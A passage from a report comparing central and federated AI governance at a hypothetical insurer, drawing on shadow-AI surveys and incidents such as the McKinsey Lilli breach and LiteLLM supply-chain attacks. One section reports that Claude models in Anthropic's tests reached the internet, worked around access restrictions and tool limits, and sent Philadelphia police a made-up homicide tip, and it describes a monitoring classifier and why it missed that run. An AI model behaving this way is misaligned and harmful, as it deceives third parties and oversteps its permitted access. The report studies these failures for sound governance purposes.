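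The result of the review was not public when Politico's story appeared. On February 5, 2026, Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala to request the findings, the records behind the exception and a copy of every uploaded document. Grassley (2026) set a deadline of February 19 and also asked whether anybody had tried to get OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, to remove the documents. An organization can make that request only if it knows what its employee uploaded, so a good record helps it respond to an upload as well as notice it.

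The alerts also concerned the head of the agency. In a free-standing organization, the analyst who saw them would have had to report their own boss. CISA is a unit of a larger department, so people outside the agency could run the review. This favors having a center that can see into the units, but it also suggests that the center needs somebody above it. If the account of Tarn's chief information officer set off an alert, one of the officer's own staff would probably receive it, unless Tarn had arranged for such alerts to go to someone else, such as the board's audit committee.

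### Six days at Community Bank

Almost all the public information about the incident at Community Bank, a regional bank in Pennsylvania, concerns what happened after it was discovered. On May 5, 2026, the bank learned that someone had used an unauthorized AI application to handle customer information. CB Financial Services' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to investors from the bank's parent company, lists names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth among the data exposed. On May 7 the parent company judged the incident to be material, roughly meaning important to investors, because of the volume and sensitivity of the data. It filed the notice on May 11, six days after the discovery.

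A US public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material, and CB Financial Services did so in two. The incident did not interrupt the bank's services, and the company expected no material effect on its finances. WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, calls this the first such notice to result from unauthorized use of an AI tool. The firm presumes that an employee used the tool to work more efficiently.

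The notice omits the date the data left the bank and how the bank found out, which could have been through an alert, a colleague or the person who used the application. The six days therefore measure how long the company took to act after it noticed the leak. Noticing it may have taken an hour or a year. A company that takes months to discover a leak can still meet the disclosure deadline, because the deadline runs from the judgment that the incident is material.

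Once it knew about the leak, the bank still had to find out whose data it involved. The investigation into the scope and root cause was still open when the notice went out. According to the law firm, most state laws allow 30 to 90 days to tell affected people. At Tarn, identifying the affected customers would be much harder in some of the table's four cases than in others. If the handler had used a central platform that stores prompts, an analyst could search the log and list the customers, perhaps in an afternoon. If the handler had used a private account on a phone and deleted the conversations, Tarn might have to warn every customer whose file that handler had opened in recent months.

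The bank's case also bears on who needs to hear about a leak. The parent company owes the disclosure to investors, but a problem usually comes to light in a unit. In a decentralized deployment, the head of claims would have to realize that a spreadsheet pasted into a chatbot might concern the securities regulator, and might easily just speak to the employee privately instead. Wilson Sonsini recommends that companies' incident response plans specify what triggers an assessment of whether an incident is material and how to escalate it. A center can write such a plan and require units to follow it, even if the units choose their own tools.

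### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has close to ideal central records. It tests its models itself, keeps transcripts of what they do, and employs AI security specialists. If complete central records were enough for quick detection, Anthropic should have detected problems quickly.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted its competitor Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic searched the logs of 141,006 test runs where Claude might have been able to get online, and found three incidents in which it had. Anthropic already had these records, but searched them for such incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure.

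If each of the three incidents took up a single run, a person who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding at least one. Reading every run, at ten minutes each, would take one person about 13 years. Finding incidents at this scale requires software, and someone has to tell the software what to look for.

Anthropic disclosed more cases on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It had also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company described the real-world impact as minimal and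 notified each agency.

In one case, involving the Philadelphia police, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out on July 18. The model reached a page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

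Anthropic then had a record of the run, and the police had the false tip itself. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. They then found it among the website's tips, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The spam label kept the tip from wasting detectives' time, but it probably also meant that nobody wondered where the tip had come from.

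CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on October 7. That was 81 days after the model sent the tip, which includes both the time Anthropic took to find the run and the time it took to report it. The police put the delay in detecting and reporting the tip at two months and called it unacceptable. According to Сизов's *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026), the company found the October cases in a review of its models' activity that began in July, so the review was under way for most of the 81 days.

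The tip was probably hard to find because it did not look like a violation. The model was supposed to be on the internet, so a search for escapes from the test environment would have missed the run. A search for broken instructions might have missed it too, since the instructions allowed forms.

Anthropic has tried to shorten the steps. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts events into categories) that monitors tests while they run. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Noticing a problem and starting to act on it then take moments instead of weeks. But the model that sent the tip had internet access as part of its task, so a classifier with these triggers would probably have let the form through.

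The company therefore also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Tarn could likewise prevent an AI agent that fills in forms on other companies' websites from submitting them until the security team has shown that it can spot a bad submission.

Anthropic's experience counts against the assumption that a central record leads to prompt detection, but the comparison with an office is imperfect. Nobody was waiting for the result of the test run, but a Tarn handler who had asked an agent to complete a form would have wanted to know how it went, and might have read what the agent wrote. The records were also useful later, because Anthropic could go back to them with questions nobody had thought of when the tests ran. Tarn could do this with the central platform's log, and with the claims tool's log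 if the vendor exports the text, but not with conversations on the handler's phone.

### Testing the alarm

An organization does not need a real incident to find out how long it would take to notice one. Wilson Sonsini suggests tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary AI incident. These are a good way to practice responding, but they cannot test noticing because everyone in the room already knows that something has happened.

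To test how well it notices data going to AI tools, Tarn's security team could create files on invented customers and ask volunteers to send them to such tools on ordinary working days, without warning the analysts. Suppose the volunteers paste 20 files into personal chatbot accounts on company laptops. The sensors record 12 of them, an analyst opens 5 of the alerts, and 2 volunteers get a phone call within a day. Tarn would then know that it missed eight incidents because the sensors did not record them, seven because nobody opened the alerts, and three because nobody followed up. New sensors would address only the eight unrecorded incidents, while a second analyst might help more.

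Tarn could run the same exercise on the central platform to see how much better it is than the laptops. The results would be rough with so few files, but they would still show a large difference if there is one, and Tarn could repeat the test every few months.

Tarn should test the units as well, since they are supposed to catch what the filters miss. The medical adviser could remove a diagnosis from a few summaries of closed claims, mix them in with the handlers' usual training cases, and count how many of the altered summaries the handlers send back.

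## Whether central control pushes employees to unapproved AI

Tarn Mutual can test its alarms only on tools and devices it controls, not on a handler's private phone. A central policy could improve the records on approved tools and still cause the company to notice less overall if it also led people to use AI on their phones.

Central control can mean three quite different policies:

- A ban forbids staff to use generative AI for work. Some companies also block the chatbots' websites, while others only send a memo.
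- Under a supply policy, the company gives everyone one approved tool and leaves other AI sites open.
- Under a supply-and-block policy, the company provides an approved tool and blocks the rest on its own devices. CISA worked this way, apart from exceptions like the one its acting director had.

Supporters of a central platform expect a good approved tool to replace private accounts. They think the handler used a private account on the phone because a customer was about to call, and would use the company's assistant if it summarized the file equally well. Critics expect people to leave a tool that is poor or closely monitored. If the assistant cannot read scanned letters, the handler will go back to the phone, as the older research on shadow IT would predict. The handler might also do so to keep a manager from reading an embarrassing question.

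Both sides could be right about different tools, so the effect depends largely on how good central platforms usually are and how staff feel about being monitored.

### How common unapproved use is

Estimates of shadow AI range from 17% to 81%. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) is the largest survey, covering 48,000 people. Its workplace figures come from the about 32,000 who had jobs (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, 2025).

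Most of the other estimates come from companies that sell something related. The computer maker Lenovo surveyed staff at large firms, according to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. Netskope, a security company, counted traffic on its customers' networks instead of surveying people. UpGuard, which monitors cyber risks, surveyed employees and security leaders. PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT incidents, commissioned the survey described in Janke (2026), *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization*. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports a survey by the news site Cybernews, and Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* reports one by Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells AI tools to hospitals.

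| Reported by | Sample | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fierce Healthcare | 518 US health professionals, December 2025 | 17% | Have used an unauthorized AI tool |
| HCAMag | 6,000 employees of firms with at least 1,000 staff, 12 countries, December 2025 and January 2026 | 20–33% | Use AI outside the IT department's oversight |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | About 32,000 workers, 47 countries, published in 2025 | 44% | AI users who have broken their employer's AI policies |
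| Netskope | Customers' network traffic, October 2024 to October 2025 | 47% | Generative AI users on personal accounts |
| Journal of Accountancy | More than 1,000 US employees | 59% | Use AI tools without formal approval |
| Janke | 1,250 office staff at firms with at least $500 million in revenue, four countries, April 2026 | 66% | Have used AI while believing that company policy forbade it |
| UpGuard | 1,000 employees worldwide | 81% | Use unapproved AI tools |

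Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. About four in five employees in UpGuard's survey used unapproved tools, but only half did so regularly, according to CIO Dive. PagerDuty's respondents may have broken the rule only once.

In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 41% of employees said their organization had neither a policy guiding the use of generative AI nor a ban on it. Another 34% said it had a policy, 6% said it had a ban, and 19% did not know. An employee who uses a free chatbot at an organization with no policy is using shadow AI, because nobody approved it, but should not be counted among the 44% who broke a policy.

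Netskope's 47% is the share of generative AI users who were on personal accounts, and only 15% of users in the average organization used generative AI apps in a given month. Together, these figures suggest that about 7% of all users were on personal accounts. Some of the gap between this and the survey figures is use that Netskope cannot see, such as anything on a handler's phone. However, survey respondents can forget or lie, a problem that network traffic data doesn't have. The Melbourne researchers suspect that their survey understates inappropriate use even though it was anonymous.

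Some widely quoted figures count conversations or tools rather than people. Gomez (2026), in *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks*, reports that nearly half of workplace AI conversations use personal accounts. SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* counts tools. An employee who tries ten obscure browser extensions adds ten to the tool count but may do all their real work in the company's assistant.

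These estimates show that shadow AI is common, but not which arrangement produces more of it, because none of them separates firms with a central platform from federated or decentralized ones.

### When staff get an approved tool

Netskope's figures for a single year best show what happens as companies supply AI tools. The share of generative AI users on personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share on accounts managed by their organization rose from 25% to 62%. These shares overlap because some people use both kinds, and that group grew from 4% to 9%. Managed accounts appear to be replacing personal ones, as supporters of a central platform predict.

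But the number of generative AI users also tripled in the average organization. A company with 100 users at the start would have had 78 on personal accounts. A year later, it would have had 300 users, 141 of them on personal accounts. Supplying tools may have slowed the growth in personal account use, but the number of people using personal accounts still rose.

Netskope takes the growing overlap between managed and personal accounts as a sign that companies' tools still lack the convenience or features people want. A less worrying reading is that the overlap grew because far more people had managed accounts. The share of managed-account users who also used a personal account barely changed, going from 16% (4 of every 25) to 15% (9 of every 62). DigiWorld's *Always-on AI puts European data governance under pressure* gives figures for European organizations that show a similar pattern, with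 the share falling from 25% (7 of every 28) to 21% (15 of every 72).

So roughly one person in five to seven keeps a private account even after starting to use the company's. The true share is probably higher, since these figures leave out phone use. They also don't cover employees who never opened the company's tool.

The Cybernews survey supports the same conclusion. In it, 52% of respondents said their employer provided approved AI tools, and only 33% said those tools fully met their needs. The published summary does not make clear whether the 33% is a share of all employees or of those with approved tools. If it is a share of all employees, nearly two-thirds of those with approved tools were fully satisfied; otherwise, only a third were. Either way, 59% used shadow AI and only 48% lacked approved tools, so at least 11% of employees, or one in five of those with approved tools, used unapproved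 ones anyway.

In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 45% of care providers and more than half of administrators gave a faster workflow as a reason for using unapproved tools, HMP Global Learning Network reports. Fewer (27% of providers and nearly 40% of administrators) cited better functionality or the lack of an approved alternative. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, an analysis of physicians' written answers, found that they used unauthorized tools mainly because they lacked approved ones that were easy to access and worked with their other systems. Few physicians might therefore switch to an approved tool that takes several clicks and a separate login.

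Liu, Shan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 340 full-time employees online for *Corporate AI Inadequacy and Employee Shadow Generative AI Usage*, which examines the emotions behind the choice to use unapproved AI. People whose companies offered inadequate AI felt more frustrated with the company's resources but had less fear of missing out, meaning fear of falling behind as others adopt AI. A plausible explanation is that employees see fewer colleagues getting ahead with AI when their whole company is slow to adopt it.

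This complicates the case for improving the tool. If Tarn replaced its clumsy assistant with a good one, handlers would be less frustrated, but some might start to worry that colleagues were getting ahead and look for an even better tool. The study found that the two emotions have different effects on shadow use. It surveyed people only once, so it also cannot rule out that those who already use outside tools judge the company's tool more harshly.

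Good AI governance in general is associated with less shadow AI use, at least in US health care. Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes ‘mainstream’ in healthcare* reports that front-line workers at organizations with mature AI governance were 30% less likely to use shadow AI every week. These organizations probably differ in many ways, including the quality of their approved tools, so the figure does not show what any one policy would achieve.

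Some articles on shadow AI report a much larger effect, that approved tools cut unauthorized use by 89%. For example, an opinion piece in TechRadar by a director at the company Resilience attributes this result to one healthcare system that replaced a ban with approved tools. The piece does not name the system, cite a source, or explain how unauthorized use was measured before or after, so the figure cannot be used as evidence.

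Aona's *How an Australian healthcare organisation cut Shadow AI prompts by 92.8%* gives a little more detail. Aona sells software that steers staff toward approved AI tools, and the customer is again anonymous. The organization blocked unapproved tools and guided staff to Microsoft Copilot, and prompts outside the approved tool fell by 92.8% in 30 days. Because the organization did both, the drop can't be attributed to Copilot alone. Aona's product works through a browser extension, so if some employees moved to unapproved tools on their phones, it would have recorded fewer prompts even though that use continued.

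### Samsung's ban and what came after

Samsung is the usual example of a ban, but the leaks that led to it happened on a tool the company had allowed. In March 2023 its semiconductor division let engineers use ChatGPT. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Why boards should be nervous about the rise of “shadow AI”*, the company recorded three leaks within 20 days. One engineer pasted in source code to fix a bug, another pasted in code for finding defective chips, and a third entered the transcript of a confidential meeting to turn it into notes.

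Fortune (2023) reports that the company announced the ban to staff in a memo at the start of May, threatening punishment up to dismissal, and later described the ban as temporary.

By June 2026 Samsung had reversed course. Its Device Experience division, which makes appliances, let staff use ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude from June 12, as Nam (2026) reports in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*. Staff there could choose among the tools, according to Inven Global's *Samsung Electronics Officially Approves Use of External Generative AI Tools*. The semiconductor division already had Claude and added ChatGPT on June 12, with Gemini due later in the year (TechBriefly, 2026). On June 21, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced access to both tools for all Samsung employees in Korea and for the Device Experience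 division worldwide.

BusinessThink interprets the wider access as a concession that governed use protects a company better than restriction does. That may be right, but Samsung's announced aim was to speed up its adoption of AI, and it had been relying on in-house models in the meantime. These accounts give no count of employees who secretly used chatbots during the ban. Samsung's history shows that a large company found a ban not worth keeping, but not that the ban drove people to unapproved AI. Samsung ended up with several approved tools and some differences between divisions, which is closer to Tarn's list of tools than to one platform for everybody.

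### Whether bans and blocks work

Better evidence on bans comes from the Melbourne and KPMG survey, which also asked AI users whether they had done things like uploading company information to public AI tools. Among employees whose organization had banned generative AI, 67% said they had, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. The researchers conclude that outright bans may be ineffective.

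This conclusion does not follow from the percentages alone, because they cover only employees who use AI. In a company with a ban, everyone who still uses generative AI is ignoring the ban, so they are probably more willing than most to ignore other rules. Suppose that 25 of every 100 employees use AI under a ban, and 60 of every 100 under a guiding policy (both numbers are invented). Then about 17 employees in the first company have uploaded something they shouldn't have, compared with 34 in the second, so the ban would have halved the number. But if 60 of every 100 employees used AI in both companies, about 40 would have done so under the ban and 34 under the guiding policy.

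The survey suggests that rules deter at least some people. About 27% of employees never used AI intentionally at work, and 14% of those, or nearly 4% of all employees, said one reason was that AI tools were not approved or allowed.

People with a strong need for AI are harder to deter from using it. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, for whom AI can do much more than save typing. One described being unable to press a series of buttons to find a chat message while colleagues waited in a meeting. Some participants whose companies had banned generative AI admitted using it secretly, and three had used it on a personal laptop to keep it off company devices. Another, who occasionally supervised colleagues, had ignored those colleagues' use several times. A ban at Tarn would probably fail too with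 a handler who has dyslexia and relies on a chatbot to get through long files.

Several vendors' surveys suggest that many employees would evade restrictions. In research by the company Software AG, cited by TechRadar, 46% of employees said they would keep using unapproved tools after an explicit ban. In UpGuard's survey, 45% of workers found ways around blocks on applications. Blocking still reduces use if more than half of workers don't get around it, although UpGuard concludes that blocking fails.

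Netskope considers blocking very effective. Nine in ten of its customers block AI apps, with an average of ten apps blocked. The number of generative AI apps it tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, but the average organization went from using six to using only eight. The blocks keep most new apps off company networks. Netskope would not see an employee who switches from a laptop to a phone to open a blocked app, and the survey evidence suggests that some do.

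### A model in which bans barely help

*Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) quantifies the argument against bans. "Bring your own AI" is its term for employees' use of AI through personal accounts, outside the company's identity and security controls. The paper arranges policies on a five-level ladder and finds that a ban barely changes risk, while layered controls reduce it substantially.

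The model counts how many of seven kinds of technical control a company has in place. They include data loss prevention, a web filter, and software that finds where sensitive data sits. From this count it calculates the share of the protection in standard AI risk frameworks that the company cannot enforce on personal accounts:

gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × controls ÷ 7)

The 0.77 is the gap with no controls at all. It follows from an assumption that a company can apply only a quarter of what the frameworks cover to accounts that employees own. The 0.9 means that even all seven controls leave a tenth of the gap open. Working through the formula gives these results:

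| Level | What the company does | Controls | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prohibition | Issues a ban | 0 | 0.77 |
| 2. Awareness | Gives informal guidance and scans for sensitive data | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3. Guardrails | Provides an approved tool, training, data loss prevention and a web filter | 3 | 0.47 |
| 4. Integrated | Adds named owners, human checks and controls on cloud services and access | 6 | 0.18 |
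| 5. Optimized | Monitors continuously and enforces rules automatically | 7 | 0.08 |

A ban scores badly because the first level has no technical controls by definition. If Tarn banned AI and also ran the three controls of the third level, its gap would be 0.47, the same as if it had supplied a tool. The formula has no term for whether an approved tool exists or for how many people move to their phones, so it cannot show that a ban drives people to shadow AI or that a good tool brings them back. It shows only that a ban without enforcement is weak, and that is an assumption of the model.

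Bello and Hastings describe their model as directional rather than empirical, and they left training and accountability out of the numbers because they had no defensible way to quantify them. The ranking of the levels stayed the same when they varied the assumed value of 0.25 between 0.15 and 0.40, but it could hardly have changed, because every added control shrinks the gap in the formula. Their verbal argument is more relevant to whether central control pushes employees to unapproved AI. Drawing on earlier literature, they argue that prohibition without a usable alternative tends to turn visible experiments into hidden use.

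### When staff feel watched

Scrutiny can put employees off an approved tool even if it works well. In PagerDuty's survey, a third of those who used AI for work said they would hide it to avoid scrutiny from managers or leadership, and 39% said they would rather use AI without telling anyone than disclose it and risk hearing that it was not allowed. The latter share was 47% at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. These answers fit the idea that scrutiny leads employees to hide their AI use, but they show only what people say they would do. Testing the idea would require comparing similar groups of employees with and without monitoring.

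Other answers suggest that staff do not object to control itself. *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*, from Help Net Security, reports that 70% of employees in the Lenovo survey would find stricter policies on AI use reassuring. According to HCAMag, only 17% doubted that employer-provided AI tools protected their privacy and personal data, while 23% doubted that the tools always gave reliable information. So for most people, the quality of the tool may matter more than who can read the logs of their AI use.

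Employees may also turn to unapproved AI if they think the rules are unfair. In PagerDuty's survey, 81% of respondents believed their company applied its AI rules differently to leaders than to everyone else. They may well be right, since 93% of the executives and senior managers in the Cybernews survey used unapproved AI. If Tarn's directors keep their private chatbots, a stricter rule for claims handlers will look arbitrary.

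Huang (2026), in *Effects of Task Type and Organization Identification on Shadow AI Usage*, proposes that employees often use unauthorized AI to benefit their organization, and has designed an experiment on how they justify it to themselves. If so, threats will deter unauthorized AI use less than they deter theft, because a claims handler who pastes a file into a chatbot to settle a claim faster feels loyal as well as guilty.

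Tarn could reduce the discomfort and still log everything on the central platform if it let only the security team open conversations, and only after an alert, and told staff about this rule. Handlers would then have less reason to worry that a curious manager might read their conversations. The company would lose the chance to spot problems by casual reading, but this is probably a small loss because people read so few of the logs.

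### How many incidents somebody notices

Whether central control is worth some extra shadow AI depends on how much it improves detection elsewhere. A simple formula captures the trade-off. Let *s* be the share of AI incidents that arise on approved tools, *p* the chance that the company notices one of those, and *q* the chance that it notices one that arises anywhere else. Then:

share of incidents noticed = *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *q*

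Here are invented values for Tarn under a strict central platform and under its federated arrangement:

| Arrangement | *s* | *p* | *q* | Share noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict central platform | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.48 + 0.04 = 0.52 |
| Federated, with a list of tools | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.54 + 0.01 = 0.55 |

Incidents on the central platform are more likely to be detected, but the platform covers fewer incidents, so the federated arrangement comes out slightly ahead. The result is sensitive to *s*. If the other values stay the same, the central platform does better when more than about 64% of incidents arise on it.

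It is unclear whether a real company would be above or below 64%. In Netskope's data, about 85% of people with a managed account use nothing else on the company network, which suggests that a central platform most staff use could exceed 64%. But *s* is a share of incidents, and private accounts may produce more incidents per user because no filter checks what people paste. None of the surveys cited here shows that a federated company would reach 90%.

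Tarn could estimate private use with an old survey technique in which a "yes" doesn't reveal what any one person did. Each of 200 employees secretly flips a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" regardless, and those who get tails say honestly whether they used a private AI account for work that month. If 130 answer "yes", about 100 of them did so because of the coin. The other 30 come from the roughly 100 who answered honestly, so about 30% of staff used a private account.

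The result also depends on *q*, the chance of noticing incidents outside approved tools. If *q* were above 0.2 instead of 0.1, the central platform would do better even with only 60% of incidents on it. In PagerDuty's survey, 48% of employees who used AI outside company policy faced formal consequences, but this doesn't imply that *q* is much higher than 0.1, because most of them probably broke the policy many times. If *q* is 0.1, someone who breaks the policy seven times has a 52% chance of getting caught at least once.

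The formula has separate terms for *s* and *p*, but a measure that raises one may lower the other. Suppose Tarn let managers read every conversation on the central platform, which raised *p* from 0.8 to 0.9. If enough people switched to their phones in response to lower *s* from 0.6 to 0.5, the share noticed would fall from 0.52 to 0.50.

It also leaves out the number of incidents. Out of 100 incidents, Tarn would miss 48 under the strict central platform and 45 under the federated arrangement. There would be fewer incidents to miss if strict control discouraged some people from using AI at all, or if the gateway prevented some leaks. If the central platform reduced incidents from 100 to 93, Tarn would miss fewer than under the federated arrangement. A very good central tool could instead increase incidents, since people would use AI for more of their work and make more mistakes with it.

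Using a single value of *p* treats leaks and content errors alike, although the security team is better placed to notice leaks and a unit's own staff are better placed to notice bad summaries. The formula also gives every incident the same weight and ignores how long it takes to notice one. A spreadsheet of 100,000 customers' records, pasted into a private account and discovered a year later, could do more harm than all the bad summaries Tarn catches in the same year.

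## Whether a single platform makes failures larger

The largest leak at Tarn Mutual might well come from an approved tool. A handler with a private chatbot account can leak only the files they have opened, while an intruder on the central platform might reach every conversation anyone in the company has had with it. Critics of central platforms argue that central control makes each incident bigger, even if it makes incidents rarer, as the university study suggests for breaches in general. Supporters reply that separate tools often depend on the same few suppliers, so one failure can affect all of them anyway.

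### McKinsey's chat archive

The consulting firm McKinsey built an internal AI platform called Lilli, which its consultants use to search the firm's research and chat with a model. On February 28, 2026, an AI agent run by the security startup CodeWall gained access to the platform's production systems, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412*. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that this took two hours and cost $20 in model use. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, said a model had picked McKinsey after he asked it for prominent organizations that publish rules for outside security testing.

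The weakness was of an old and common kind. Some of the platform's connections did not require a login, and one of these handled database queries unsafely. Price said McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years.

CodeWall reported access to 46.5 million chat messages in plain text and 57,000 user accounts. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) also counts 728,000 confidential files, but OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026) describes these as file names. If only the names were exposed, that would be consistent with McKinsey's statement, reported by ig.technology, that it stored the underlying files separately and they were never at risk.

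McKinsey fixed the flaw within hours. Its investigation, supported by a forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorized person had accessed client data. CodeWall's figures describe what its agent could reach, which may be far more than it read or copied. But the lack of evidence does not rule out unauthorized access, especially if the weakness had existed for two years.

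Lilli's database held the chat histories of 57,000 accounts, averaging about 800 messages each. An intruder who broke into one consultant's private chatbot account might have found a single history of that length.

At McKinsey, the intruder could read the stored conversations that would help an oversight team trace a leak. Wharton describes a similar problem at Sears Home Services, a US repair business, where a researcher found three databases with no password or encryption. They held 3.7 million transcripts from its customer chatbots and 1.4 million audio recordings, some of which kept capturing household noise after the call ended. Wharton partly blames the practice of logging every interaction for training or quality purposes.

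The database also held Lilli's 95 system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to answer, and the agent had permission to edit them. A malicious intruder could have altered the advice Lilli gave to every consultant without touching the program's code. At Tarn, one added line telling a company-wide assistant to leave out old diagnoses would affect every claims summary from the next morning, and a handler might not notice for weeks. If each of the eight units ran its own tool, an intruder would have to break into all eight to do the same damage.

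### One error at Microsoft

Customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot can set a data loss prevention rule that keeps the assistant from processing emails and files labeled confidential. In January 2026 the rule stopped working, or turned out never to have worked, for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) says that customers first reported the problem on January 21. Microsoft attributed it to a code error in an advisory on February 3, and was rolling out a fix by February 10. One supplier's error can spread across the product's whole customer base of 15 million paid seats, though that figure is not a count of the people affected in this case.

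The harm was probably small. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) quotes Microsoft's statement that the bug gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorized to see. A handler could therefore get a summary of confidential email only from mailboxes they could already open. Mailbox permissions were a second barrier that still worked when the rule failed.

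If Tarn's eight units had each bought Copilot separately, the rule would have failed in all eight. A central team might have found the fault sooner, though. Even the writer at Office365ITPros, a Microsoft 365 specialist with an affected account, learned of the problem only from a reader's comment. A simple test is to send a message labeled confidential and then ask the assistant about it. Tarn's central team could run it every morning in each mail folder, which few units would bother to do.

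### Stolen keys to the models

Even a gateway that stores no conversations is worth attacking because it holds credentials for the vendors' services. In 2026 attackers twice got malicious code into official releases of LiteLLM, open-source gateway software that many teams run themselves.

OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) dates the first attack to March. The attackers had compromised a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system installed automatically, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for only 40 minutes, but the security company CloudSEK estimates that they affected 2,500 organizations. CloudSEK based this estimate on signs of exposure, not confirmed data loss, and says it needs independent verification.

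The second attack came on October 21. LiteLLM had accidentally published a master key in May and removed the file without revoking the key, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). An attacker used the key to take control of the project's code and release a version that stole credentials. The package was online for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen logins to see which of Amazon's AI models they gave access to. LiteLLM confirmed the compromise in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026).

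Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, explains that this version of LiteLLM took the model vendors' keys from the gateway's database, along with passwords saved in browsers and logins for cloud services. If Tarn had installed it on its gateway, the attacker could have obtained the keys to every model at once.

Letting each unit choose its own tools would not have kept Tarn safe, because developers also build LiteLLM into other programs as a library. Several of the units' tools might contain it without anyone at Tarn knowing. A central team could wait a few days before installing new versions, which would have avoided both attacks, although it would have to install urgent security fixes sooner. After an attack, the team could also replace the stolen keys for all eight units.

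### Many suppliers, many ways in

An organization that buys from many vendors is exposed to the mistakes of each. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into internal systems at Anthropic in under 12 hours, while testing under a program that lets outside researchers look for weaknesses. By Anthropic's account, Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The 12 hours cover only the successful phase, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic*.

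Cathedral's agents got in through ordinary business software from other companies, used for administration, sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral says they reached data including salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models, according to Chowdhary's *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026). Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of systems. These held some business contacts and basic account records, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting. The researchers did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or its model weights. Anthropic says that Cathedral overstated the national security implications and did not fully disclose its testing, while Cathedral says it minimized its access to data.

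The case supports the argument that more suppliers give attackers more ways in. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Post. He called the risk from outside applications connected to a company's systems a widespread problem and thought Anthropic could have managed its vendors better. Those connections also make a breach larger. If the claims department's summarizer can read a shared mailbox, a break-in at its vendor could expose the mailbox as well as the summaries.

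The incident also shows that a company can watch many suppliers centrally. In *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed their fixes. Tarn's federated arrangement would need to be able to monitor and disable every tool on its list.

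### Frequency against size

As a hypothetical example, suppose Tarn has 100 units of sensitive data and a single platform has a 2% chance each year of a breach that exposes all of it. The expected loss is 0.02 × 100 = 2 units a year.

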